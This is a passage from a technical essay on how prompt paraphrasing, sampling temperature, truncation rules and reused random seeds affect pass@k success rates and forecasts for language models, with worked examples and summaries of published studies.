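Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.8 under one prompt wording and never solves it under another. If each of four attempts picks a wording at random, the chance of at least one success is 0.87, the same as with a constant success rate of 0.4. One run in sixteen uses the bad wording all four times. Using each wording twice prevents this and makes the number of successes underdispersed, with a variance of 0.32 compared with 0.96 for a binomial count with a rate of 0.4. Keeping one randomly chosen wording for all four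 attempts produces overdispersion, with a variance of 2.88.

When successes are rare, splitting attempts evenly between wordings is only slightly better than drawing a wording at random for each attempt. In the example with rates of 0 and 0.02, making 500 attempts with a good wording and 500 with a bad one gives a miss rate of 0.000041, against 0.000043 for random draws. Almost all of the benefit in this example comes from not relying on a single wording.

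Suppose a forecaster knows each problem's success rate averaged over prompt wordings, p̄, and predicts pass@k as 1 - (1 - p̄)^k. The forecast is too high if the large run uses one randomly chosen wording for every attempt, correct if it draws a new wording at random for each attempt, and slightly too low if it divides the attempts evenly among a fixed list of wordings.

### How much a paraphrase changes the success rate

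The size of these effects depends on how much p_c varies between wordings of the same problem. In an early measurement, *Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase problems from GSM8K and then attempt each version 40 times at a temperature of 0.7. On one problem, the success rate went from 5% with the original wording to 100% with the paraphrase.

That problem was an extreme case, but large changes were common. The success rate rose by more than 25 points for 11.7% of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 points for 13%. Chance explains little of this, because if two wordings had the same underlying success rate, two sets of 40 attempts would differ by more than 25 points in a given direction at most about 1% of the time.

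They then split 40 attempts over several paraphrases and took the most common answer. With eight paraphrases and five attempts each, this answer was right on 79.3% of the 300 GSM8K problems they sampled, compared with 76.3% for the original wording and 72.2% for one paraphrase. The gain was larger on problems where at most half of the original attempts had succeeded, with accuracy rising from 24.5% to 39.4%. But these problems were selected because the original wording did badly on them, so a new wording would help on average even if it were no better in general.

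These are majority-vote figures, which can change differently from pass@k. As the number of attempts grows, a majority vote is right only if the correct answer is the most common one, while pass@k rises towards 1 as long as the correct answer has any chance of appearing. Changing the wording spreads probability over more answers, which can raise pass@k even when it makes a wrong answer the most common.

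Paraphrases by people show a similar sensitivity in other kinds of reasoning. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems. Some problems ask whether a new piece of information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, and others ask which of two explanations fits a pair of observations better. Their measure P_C is the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, then

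P_C = 1 - 2 E[θ(1 - θ)]

with the average taken over problems. Suppose that a model has an accuracy of 80%. If it gets each problem right under every wording or wrong under every wording, P_C is 1. If it instead gets 80% of the wordings right on every problem, P_C is 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy.

This measure translates directly into pass@k. For two attempts with different random wordings of the same problem, the equations above give

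pass@2 = s + (1 - P_C)/2

where s is the accuracy over all wordings. The model with P_C = 1 stays at 0.80 with a second wording, while the one with P_C = 0.68 reaches 0.96. Inconsistency is a defect for a user who asks once, but it helps someone who can rephrase the question and check the answers.

Srikanth and colleagues found that consistency increased greatly with pretraining but not with fine-tuning on the task. None of their models combined high accuracy with high consistency. These models and GPT-3.5-turbo predate current ones, so the figures show what kind of variation to look for but are a poor guide to its size today.

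### Brittlebench and the problem of single runs

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. The researchers changed each question in 15 ways that should leave its answer the same. Some changes added typos, split words or dropped common words. Others padded the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or new lines, or added a persona or an emotional appeal. GPT-4o also wrote three kinds of paraphrase. For the changes most likely to alter the meaning, a judge model compared 2,400 changed questions with the originals and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer.

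Romanou and colleagues then split the variance of the right-or-wrong marks into variance between questions and variance within each question, across its changed versions. The within-question part was about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

This is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because they ran each model only once on each version of a question. For a model that samples its answers, the variance of a mark has three parts. Writing p_ic for the success rate on question i under wording c, and p̄_i for its average over wordings,

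s(1 - s) = Var(p̄_i) + E[Var_c(p_ic)] + E[p_ic(1 - p_ic)]

Variation in results comes from differences between questions, the effect of wording, and the randomness of a single attempt. The effect of wording lowers pass@k when all attempts share one wording. An experiment with only one run per version of the prompt can't separate this effect from the randomness of a single attempt.

The third part, sampling randomness, can account for half of the variance by itself. If wording had no effect on a model that samples its answers, the within-question share would be 1 - rho_b. Bay and Yearick measured rho_b between 0.41 and 0.61 on GSM8K and MATH, which would put this share between 0.39 and 0.59. A within-question share of one half is therefore compatible with no sensitivity to wording, provided that the model samples in the usual way.

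Romanou and colleagues assume that their models' outputs were close to deterministic, in which case the third part is small. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, for example. But a deterministic output is a poor measure of a success rate. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, with the rest on one wrong option. If it always picks the most probable option, its answer changes from right to wrong, although its probability of sampling the right answer falls by only two percentage points. The Brittlebench shares can't replace Var(p_c) in a pass@k formula under either reading. Estimating Var(p_c) requires several sampled attempts under each of several wordings.

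For each group of prompt changes, Romanou and colleagues took the largest drop from the original accuracy on each of six benchmarks and averaged the drops. For word-level changes such as typos, the average drop was between 6.5 and 9.4 points for all eight models. For paraphrases, it was at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7. The smallest Llama model lost 21.6 points when prompts were padded with quotation marks. These averages use the worst change in each group, so they overstate the effect of a typical change.

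Paraphrasing prompts can change individual success rates even when average accuracy barely changes. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, about a quarter of the paraphrases moved the success rate by more than 25 percentage points, but the gains and losses nearly canceled. This is the most favorable case for a run that spreads its attempts across paraphrases, because p_c varies a lot while its average hardly falls.

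In code generation, word-level changes to HumanEval prompts reduced performance almost to zero because models copied the errors into their code. For example, a prompt with split words led to code with split variable names, which failed the tests even though the logic was sound. Wordings like these add variation to the success rate mainly by lowering it to zero.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated runs can separate the parts of the variability. The researchers gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 responses for each pair of model and prompt. They counted the ideas and used an automated system to score their originality.

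| Share of variance, % | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Interaction of prompt and model | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 10.6 | 33.7 |

For a single model, the prompt and its interaction with the model account for 82% of the remaining variance in originality, but only 31% in the number of ideas. One run per prompt could not have shown this difference, because the randomness of each run would have been mixed with the effect of the prompt. Haase and colleagues warn that single samples can inflate prompt effects. Their percentages don't carry over to pass@k, because their task has no right answers and five of the ten prompts used deliberately different strategies, such as a creative persona or a worked example.

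### A theorem about varied prompts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the benefit of varied prompts in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. They compared N attempts with the same prompt to N attempts that each add a different text to the prompt, such as a role, an instruction or an idea for solving the problem. Their theorem makes two assumptions about q, the logarithm of the probability that an attempt fails under a given prompt.

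The first hypothesis is that q varies between prompts. On every problem that at least one prompt can solve, its average distance from its mean must be at least some positive number μ. The second, which they call fidelity, limits the damage from a bad prompt. If a run keeps any one of the added texts for all N attempts, its miss rate over the benchmark must be at most 1 + ε times that of the original prompt. This must hold for every N, with ε below 1. The theorem then states that

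varied miss rate ≤ (original miss rate - U)/(1 + C_N) + V

U is the share of problems that the original prompt never solves, V is the share that no prompt solves, and C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1 + ε). Varied prompts therefore lower the miss rate faster as N grows and reduce the share of problems that are never solved.

The proof takes N prompts with failure probabilities f_1 to f_N. One attempt with each fails with probability f_1 × f_2 × ... × f_N. A run that picks one of these prompts at random and keeps it fails, on average, with probability (f_1^N + ... + f_N^N)/N. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product is never larger than this average. Dividing the average by the product gives the mean of e^(N(q_j - q̄)), where q̄ is the mean of the q_j. Wang and colleagues write each term as 1 + x plus a remainder, with x = N(q_j - q̄). The x terms add up to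 zero, and the remainder is at least the smaller of x²/4 and |x|/2, so the ratio exceeds 1 by an amount that increases with the spread of q. They then use the fidelity hypothesis to replace the average over prompts with the miss rate of the original prompt, which introduces the factor 1 + ε.

The theorem establishes the direction of the effect better than its size. A single μ has to cover every solvable problem, so it is limited by the hardest one. If the success rate q on that problem averages 0.001, its average distance from that mean is at most about 0.002. The proof then guarantees an improvement of only about 1% at N = 100. Most problems vary more, so the real gain can be much larger than the bound.

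Fidelity is also a stronger condition than it seems, because it has to hold for every N. Suppose the hardest problem on a benchmark has a success rate of 0.002 with the original prompt and 0.001 with a new one, and the model solves every other problem in a few attempts with either prompt. After 1,000 attempts, the miss rate with the new prompt is 2.7 times the original, above the factor of 2 that the hypothesis allows. Wang and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a guideline for choosing prompts and note that the proof still works with small changes if most but not all prompts satisfy it.

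V is at most U if the mix includes the original prompt, because any problem that no prompt in the mix solves is also unsolved by the original. Without the original prompt, V may exceed U.

### Gains from roles, instructions and ideas

The experiments mostly used GPT-4o-mini with 100 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6. On MBPP, a set of about 400 short Python problems, pass@100 was 0.821 with the same prompt throughout. Opening each prompt with one of several roles, such as "innovator" or "perfectionist", gave almost the same result, 0.826. Varying the instructions, for example by asking for a functional style or for tests before code, gave 0.899, or about 31 more problems solved than with the same prompt. As a control, Wang and colleagues inserted lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky*, and this irrelevant variation didn't help (0.816).

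They got gains on other benchmarks by asking a model to list ideas for each problem and giving each attempt one idea from the list. The ideas came from GPT-4o-mini itself, from GPT-3.5-turbo, or from a pool of four models that included both. The table shows pass@100.

| Benchmark | Problems | Same prompt | Own ideas | GPT-3.5-turbo's ideas | Four models' ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 200 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.800 | 0.870 |
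| MATH | 100 | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.951 |

Varied prompts did better in all nine comparisons, and the pool of four models did best on each benchmark. But the first two kinds of ideas gained only one to four problems on MATH and HumanEval, which could be chance in any single comparison. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so spreading answers over more options raises pass@100 even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve. Ideas from other models also add information that GPT-4o-mini might lack, which can raise the average success rate as well as its spread. The gains therefore include more than the effect of varying the wording.

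One experiment isolates the effect of spreading attempts across ideas. GPT-3.5-turbo supplied 1, 50 or 100 distinct ideas for each HumanEval problem, and GPT-4o-mini used them to solve it. The curve was noticeably lower with a single idea and rose with more ideas. The formulas predict this order and also suggest that 50 ideas should capture nearly all of the gain. In the example with rates of 0 and 0.02, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 0.434 with one wording, 0.632 with 50 and 0.634 with 100.

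Wang and colleagues generated five types of added text and measured the success rate over 40 attempts, in five separate runs. Suggestions for flavoring cakes didn't help, and neither did repeating the question word for word. Loosely related study tips did somewhat better. Relevant ideas for solving the problem did best, ahead of plain rephrasings of the question. They attribute this to rephrasings changing the model's behavior too little for q to vary much, and to irrelevant text lowering the quality of each attempt.

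Rephrasing still helped in another experiment, with ten attempts per problem on HumanEval. The best of three rephrasing methods raised pass@10 relative to using one prompt by 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 8.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Picking the best method after seeing the results inflates these numbers a little. The gain for GPT-4o-mini is slightly larger than the 7.8% reported for the best combination of ideas and instructions on the same benchmark. The advantage of ideas over rephrasing may therefore depend on the number of attempts or on how the model writes the rephrasings.

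The gains were smaller for larger models. On HumanEval, ideas from the four-model pool raised pass@100 from 0.909 to 0.963 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.945 to 0.976 for the 32B model and from 0.963 to 0.982 for the 72B model. Wang and colleagues recommend using varied prompts mainly with smaller models, but the 72B model had only six problems left to solve, so its gain could not be large. The gain as a share of unsolved problems was 60% for the 7B model, 56% for the 32B and 50% for the 72B, a much weaker trend.

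### When new wordings lower the average rate

All the plans above draw their wordings from the same collection. In practice, a researcher usually has a carefully written original prompt and wonders whether to replace it with variants that may be worse. On a single problem, random variants beat the original only if their average success rate p̄ is higher than the original's, and they do worse at every k if it is lower.

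Variants can still give a higher pass@k over a whole benchmark, because differences at large k depend mostly on the problems that the original wording rarely solves. Suppose that on 90% of the problems the original wording has a success rate of 0.3 and the variants average 0.2, while on the other 10% the original has a rate of 0 and the variants average 0.02. The table shows pass@k for the original, for a new variant on every attempt, and for an equal split between the two.

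| Attempts k | Original wording | New variant each time | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.459 | 0.328 | 0.398 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.822 | 0.860 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.987 | 0.964 |

The variants do worse than the original until k = 16 and better after that, because the original can never solve more than 90% of the problems. On each problem, the equal split's miss rate is the geometric mean of the other two plans' miss rates, so it can't exceed their average. At k = 16, the equal split beats both.

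The measured loss in accuracy depends on how the paraphrases are produced. The naive paraphrases by GPT-3.5-turbo lowered majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K by four points when one paraphrase replaced the original. *Paraphrase and Solve* also reports a way to avoid this loss, which is to show the model eight paraphrases that raised the success rate by at least 30 points on other problems and ask for more of the same kind. Replacing the original with one such paraphrase raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.9%. The method needs some problems with known answers to measure which paraphrases helped.

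Generating ideas or paraphrases also uses tokens that could have gone to more attempts. Wang and colleagues counted the output tokens from both steps on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini. For the same total number of tokens, attempts with injected ideas solved more problems than attempts with a single prompt, and asking for 10 or 50 ideas in one request worked better than asking for one at a time. Varied instructions used about as many tokens as a fixed prompt, so they recommend trying varied instructions first.

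They also advise testing whether a kind of added text lowers output quality before using it. Such a test can mislead if it measures only single attempts. In the example above, the variants lower pass@1 from 0.27 to 0.18, so a researcher who screened them by pass@1 would reject wordings that raise pass@100 by 8.7 points.

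## Temperature and truncated sampling

Attempts in a run usually also share the same temperature and truncation settings. Changing either setting shifts each problem's success rate by a different amount, so it can change rho_b and pass@k even if the average success rate stays the same.

### How temperature changes one success rate

At each step, a language model computes a score z_i, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

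P_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

At T = 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. A lower T widens the gaps between the scores, which shifts probability toward the most probable tokens. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the token with the highest score approaches 1. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together.

Suppose that a problem depends on a single choice between a right token and a wrong one, and the wrong token's logit is higher by D. Then

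p = 1/(1 + e^(D/T))

The odds of success are e^(-D/T), so halving the temperature squares them. With D = 5, the odds are 1 to 148 at T = 1 and 1 to 22,026 at T = 0.5. As a result, pass@1,000 falls from 0.999 to 0.04. A 50% chance of at least one success takes about 100 attempts at T = 1 and about 15,300 at T = 0.5.

*CarBoN* (2025) compares sampling at a low temperature to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number. The comparison fits the outcome, but the attempts are still independent, as with any repeated wrong answer, and the low value of p already accounts for the repetition.

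### The same average with a different pass@k

Now take a benchmark of two problems, one where the wrong token's logit is higher by 1 and one where the right token's logit is higher by 1. The two success rates add up to 1 at every temperature, so their average s stays at 0.5. The intraclass correlation is then (2p - 1)^2, where p is either success rate.

| Temperature | Success rates | rho | pass@1 | pass@10 |
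|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Lowering the temperature makes the easy problem easier, which barely raises its pass@10, and makes the hard problem harder, which lowers its pass@10 a lot. As T approaches 0, rho approaches 1 and pass@k stays at 0.5 however many attempts the model makes. Two temperatures with equal pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@k.

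*Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. On HumanEval, LLaDA-8B-Instruct's pass@1 was 43.8% at two successive temperature settings, while its pass@5 rose from 48.8% to 52.6%. At a third setting, pass@1 fell to 40.2% but pass@5 rose to 59.6%.

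Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, sampled 1,024 attempts per problem at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy hardly differed between temperatures on five benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the pass@k curves for different temperatures started close together but spread apart as k grew.

### Why very high temperatures fail

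In the two-choice model, raising the temperature never lowers the success rate on a problem where the right token is less likely than the wrong one. But real answers contain many tokens, and a high temperature also makes mistakes more likely on the tokens the model would normally get right.

Suppose a correct answer needs one unlikely token, with D = 5 as before, and 200 routine tokens. At each routine step, the right token's logit is 8 higher than that of a single wrong alternative, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The model gets all the routine tokens right 94% of the time at T = 1, but only 2.7% of the time at T = 2. The overall success rate rises from 0.000045 at T = 0.5 to 0.0063 at T = 1, peaks at about 0.014 near T = 1.4, and falls to 0.002 at T = 2.

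Measured success rates have the same shape. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically made 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. On almost every problem, the success rate had a single peak. At T = 0 the model is deterministic (apart from effects that the next section covers), so the success rate is either 1 or 0. If it starts at 1, it falls as the temperature rises, and if it starts at 0, it climbs to a peak and then falls. Some easy problems peak just above T = 0, because a little randomness is enough to move the model away from a wrong first choice.

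### What truncation removes

Truncation limits the damage from unlikely tokens by removing them before the program draws. There are three common rules:

- Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Its k is unrelated to the k in pass@k.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

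The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 at a decisive step, and only the fourth leads to a correct answer. Without truncation, the success rate is 0.03 and pass@100 is 0.95. Top-k sampling with a limit of three tokens removes the fourth token. So does top-p at 0.95, because the first three tokens add up to 0.96. Min-p at 0.05 removes every token below 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, including the fourth. Under any of these rules, the success rate is zero, so pass@k is zero for every k. Such a problem adds to pi_0 and lowers the ceiling on the benchmark's pass@k.

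Truncation can also help, sometimes on the same problem. The table shows the results of applying temperature and then top-p at 0.95 to the example with one unlikely token and 200 routine ones.

| Temperature | Success rate, no truncation | pass@100 | Success rate, top-p 0.95 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0063 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.014 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
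| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.18 | 0.076 | 1.00 |

Below T = 1.70, the wrong token at the decisive step has a probability above 0.95, so the nucleus excludes the right token. Above that temperature, the nucleus includes the right token, which has a probability of at least 0.05. Truncation still removes the wrong alternatives at the routine steps, so the model no longer makes errors there. In this example, top-p makes T = 2 the best of the four temperatures instead of one of the worst.

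The success rate also depends on whether the software applies truncation or temperature first. If it truncates first, truncation always uses the wrong token's T = 1 probability of 0.993 and removes the right token, so the success rate is zero at every temperature.

Most problems are less extreme, because many different outputs are correct. The success rate becomes zero only if every acceptable output contains at least one removed token. With an open model, a researcher can run a known correct solution through the model and check whether truncation keeps each token. If it keeps them all, the success rate is above zero. The rate may still be above zero if truncation removes one, because a different correct solution may remain possible.

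### Why the best temperature can rise with k

*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows that the best temperature for a benchmark can depend on the number of attempts k only because problems respond differently to temperature. For a single problem, 1 - (1 - p)^k increases with the success rate p, so the temperature that gives the highest p is best for every k. The common explanation for using higher temperatures with more attempts, that a larger budget rewards variety, is therefore incomplete.

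A small rise in temperature changes the benchmark's pass@k by the average over problems of

k (1 - p)^(k-1) × dp/dT

At k = 1, every problem has the same weight. As k grows, the weight on problems with a high success rate shrinks towards zero, so whether a higher temperature helps depends on its effect on hard problems.

In one of Jeong's examples, half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 - 0.30T, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.25 + 0.15T, for temperatures between 0 and 1. The temperature that maximizes pass@k is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. As k grows, it approaches 0.78, where the two success rates are equal. Raising T from 0 to 0.67 lowers pass@1 from 0.425 to 0.375 but reduces the miss rate at k = 10 from 2.8% to 1.0%.

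Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls as k grows if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must always help proportionally more, or hurt proportionally less, on problems with lower success rates, and for each k the benchmark's pass@k must have a single peak as temperature varies. In an example where the first condition fails, a fifth of the problems have a success rate of 0.7 - 0.6T and the rest have 0.2 + 0.6T. The best temperature is 1 for a single attempt, 0.72 for three, and close to 0.42 for very many. The fifth that is easier at low temperatures is harder at high ones, and lowering the temperature raises its success rate. The work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real benchmarks satisfy the conditions.

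Measurements mostly show that the best temperature rises with k. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a Codex model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They sampled with top-p at 0.95, so these are the best temperatures under truncation. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) varied the prompt along with the temperature. The Codex configuration with the best pass@1 on HumanEval trailed the best configuration by 16.1 points at pass@10 and 42.7 points at pass@100.

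Raising the temperature improves pass@k only up to a point. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a code model with 2.7 billion parameters. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* tested temperatures from 0 to 1.2 with top-p at 0.95 and found that pass@k improved and then seemed to level off.

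Wang and colleagues, whose study of varied prompts is described in the previous section, ran GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. Higher temperatures generally gave a higher pass@k for both fixed and varied prompts. But the best pass@100 with varied instructions was still 2.6% above the best that a fixed prompt reached at any temperature, and the best with injected ideas was 1.3% above it.

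### Temperature in reasoning models

Wu and colleagues give the most direct evidence on recent reasoning models. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. On average, the share of problems solved at one or more temperatures from 0 to 1.2 was 7.3 percentage points higher than the share solved in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6. The gain ranged from 0.8 points for the 8B model on MATH500 to 18 points for the 1.7B model on Hi-ToM, the benchmark about characters' beliefs.

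The pooled runs had about twelve times as many attempts, so part of the gain may come from them. On AIME 2025, pooling raised the number of problems Qwen3-4B solved from 18 of 30 to 22. As a control, Wu and colleagues made 13,312 attempts per problem at T = 0.7. After GPT-5 rejected correct answers with invalid reasoning, these solved no more problems than 1,024 attempts did. Against this control, pooling temperatures gained two problems instead of four. Wu and colleagues ran no such control for the other models and benchmarks.

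Their claim that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures is also difficult to establish with 1,024 attempts. On one AIME problem, the model succeeded twice at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If the success rate were the same at both temperatures, two successes would both land at T = 0.7 a quarter of the time. With twelve temperatures and many hard problems, chance alone would make the lists of solved problems differ between temperatures.

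Orly and colleagues compared strategies with the same number of attempts and found smaller gains. They calculated the best possible division of k attempts among temperatures, which beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature was chosen separately for each k.

Splitting attempts between temperatures explains this result because it leaves fewer attempts at each one. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures, and each has a success rate of 0.02 at its own best and almost zero at the other's. With 50 attempts at each temperature, each problem has a 64% chance of being solved. If a compromise temperature gives both a success rate of 0.012, then 100 attempts there raise the chance to 70%. If the rate there is only 0.008, the chance is 55% and splitting is better. For small success rates, Orly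 and colleagues show that splitting is better only if the rate at the compromise temperature is less than half the best rate. Their measurements suggest that this is uncommon among problems of similar difficulty.

At a given k, most of the sensitivity to temperature comes from problems whose success rate is near 1/k. For k = 100, Orly and colleagues' criterion selects problems with success rates between about 0.0016 and 0.03. This makes the choice of temperature robust to the mix of difficulties. When they chose a temperature on a benchmark with a distorted mix, it usually lost less than 10% on the original mix.

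Low temperatures can also cause failures in long reasoning. *Amplify Adjacent Token Differences* (2025) found that, at low temperatures, models trained to write long chains of reasoning more often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. On AIME 2024, pass@k was generally highest at T = 0.6. A model that falls into the same loop on nearly every attempt has a success rate near zero on that problem, even if it could solve it after escaping the loop.

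Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 in its "thinking" mode, which writes out long reasoning before the answer. Pooling temperatures from 0 to 1.4 left three of the 30 problems unsolved. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning also left three unsolved, two of which were the same.

### Services that fix or ignore the temperature

Many leading commercial models no longer let users set these controls. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5, like Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenAI also restricts some of its models. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message saying that the model supports only the default temperature of 1. According to LiteLLM, software that forwards requests to many providers, OpenAI also rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include a temperature.

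A researcher who gets an error at least knows that the setting had no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as "Ignored" for Claude Sonnet 5. A researcher who ran a temperature sweep through OpenRouter would get similar results at every setting and might conclude that the model is insensitive to temperature, even though every attempt used the same temperature.

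When the provider fixes the temperature, forecasting is simpler because the pilot and the large run can't accidentally use different values. But the provider may still truncate the distribution without saying how, and the user can't raise the temperature to test whether an unsolved problem is impossible or only out of reach at the default. Varying the prompt is the main remaining way to change a problem's success rate.

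The control that remains on these models is usually effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the default effort is medium, down from high on Claude Opus 5, and advises users to repeat their effort sweeps. If a researcher compares the pass@k of the two models with code that leaves effort unset, the comparison mixes the change of model with the change of effort. Researchers can't always match the setting across models, either. For example, OpenAI lets users turn off reasoning on GPT-6 Sol by setting effort to "none", but not on GPT-6 Astra.

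### Why a forecast does not carry over

A forecast for large k depends on s, rho_b and the distribution of success rates near zero, and temperature changes all three. In the benchmark with logit gaps of +1 and -1, a pilot at T = 1 with no estimation error would give a pass@10 forecast of 0.98, but a large run at T = 0.25 would have a pass@10 of 0.58. Comparing pass@1 would not reveal the error, because it is 0.5 at both temperatures.

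The shape of the curve at large k changes as well. In the two-choice model, a small success rate is approximately e^(-D/T), so a rate of p corresponds to a gap of D = T ln(1/p). Suppose that large gaps become exponentially rarer across the benchmark, with the share of problems whose gap exceeds x proportional to e^(-λx). Then the share of problems with a success rate below p is proportional to

e^(-λT ln(1/p)) = p^(λT)

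The result of Schaeffer and colleagues implies that the miss rate then falls as k^(-λT), so the exponent is proportional to the temperature. At half the temperature, the exponent of 0.29 from the beta-binomial fit for the 8B model on MATH would become 0.145, and halving the miss rate would take about 120 times as many attempts instead of eleven times. Real answers have many tokens, so the exponent will not be exactly proportional to the temperature, but there is no reason to expect a power law fitted at one temperature to hold at another.

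Truncation makes the forecast fail more abruptly. If the pilot samples from the full vocabulary and the large run uses top-p at 0.95, the success rate drops from a small value to zero on some problems and may rise on others. In the opposite case, the researcher can't use the pilot to distinguish a problem the model would solve once in 100 untruncated attempts from one it would never solve. The researcher needs new attempts at the large run's settings, because the pilot contains no information about outputs its sampling rule excluded.

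## Reused seeds, caches and other shared randomness

Attempts at the same prompt are independent only if each uses its own random numbers, and software sometimes reuses them. A run of 1,000 attempts can therefore contain far fewer than 1,000 independent draws, even if its prompt and settings match the pilot's.

### How a seed fixes an output

Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

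To pick a token, the program can lay the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and take the token on which the next random number falls. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, so a random number of 0.62 picks it. The program then computes the probabilities for the next position and uses the next random number. If the arithmetic comes out the same both times, two attempts with the same prompt, settings and seed pick the same first token, so they have the same probabilities at the second position, and so on to the end. The two texts are then identical and get the same mark.

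A program can also set the seed once and make 100 attempts without duplicates, because each attempt uses a later part of the random number sequence. Duplicates appear when the sequence restarts.

### Counting distinct draws

Suppose that k attempts at a problem contain only U distinct draws. A copy always has the same mark as its original, so it adds nothing to the chance of a success:

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^U

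Suppose eight copies of the sampling program, called workers, run in parallel with the same list of 125 seeds. Together they make 1,000 attempts, but each draw appears eight times.

| Success rate p | 1,000 distinct draws | 125 distinct draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.99996 | 0.715 |
| 0.001 | 0.632 | 0.118 |
| 0.0001 | 0.095 | 0.012 |

A forecast that counts all 1,000 attempts as independent is too high, by a factor of nearly eight for the rarest successes. At p = 0.01 the expected number of successes is still ten, but they come in groups of eight, so the variance of the count is eight times the binomial value. An average correlation of only 0.007 between pairs of attempts produces this design effect.

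The combinatorial estimator does not correct for the duplicates in such a log. It works for correlated attempts if they are exchangeable, but here some pairs are identical and the rest are independent. If a researcher used the 1,000 attempts to estimate pass@125 at p = 0.01, a random subset of 125 would contain about 82 distinct draws. The estimate would average 0.56, while the probability that at least one of 125 independent attempts succeeds is 0.715.

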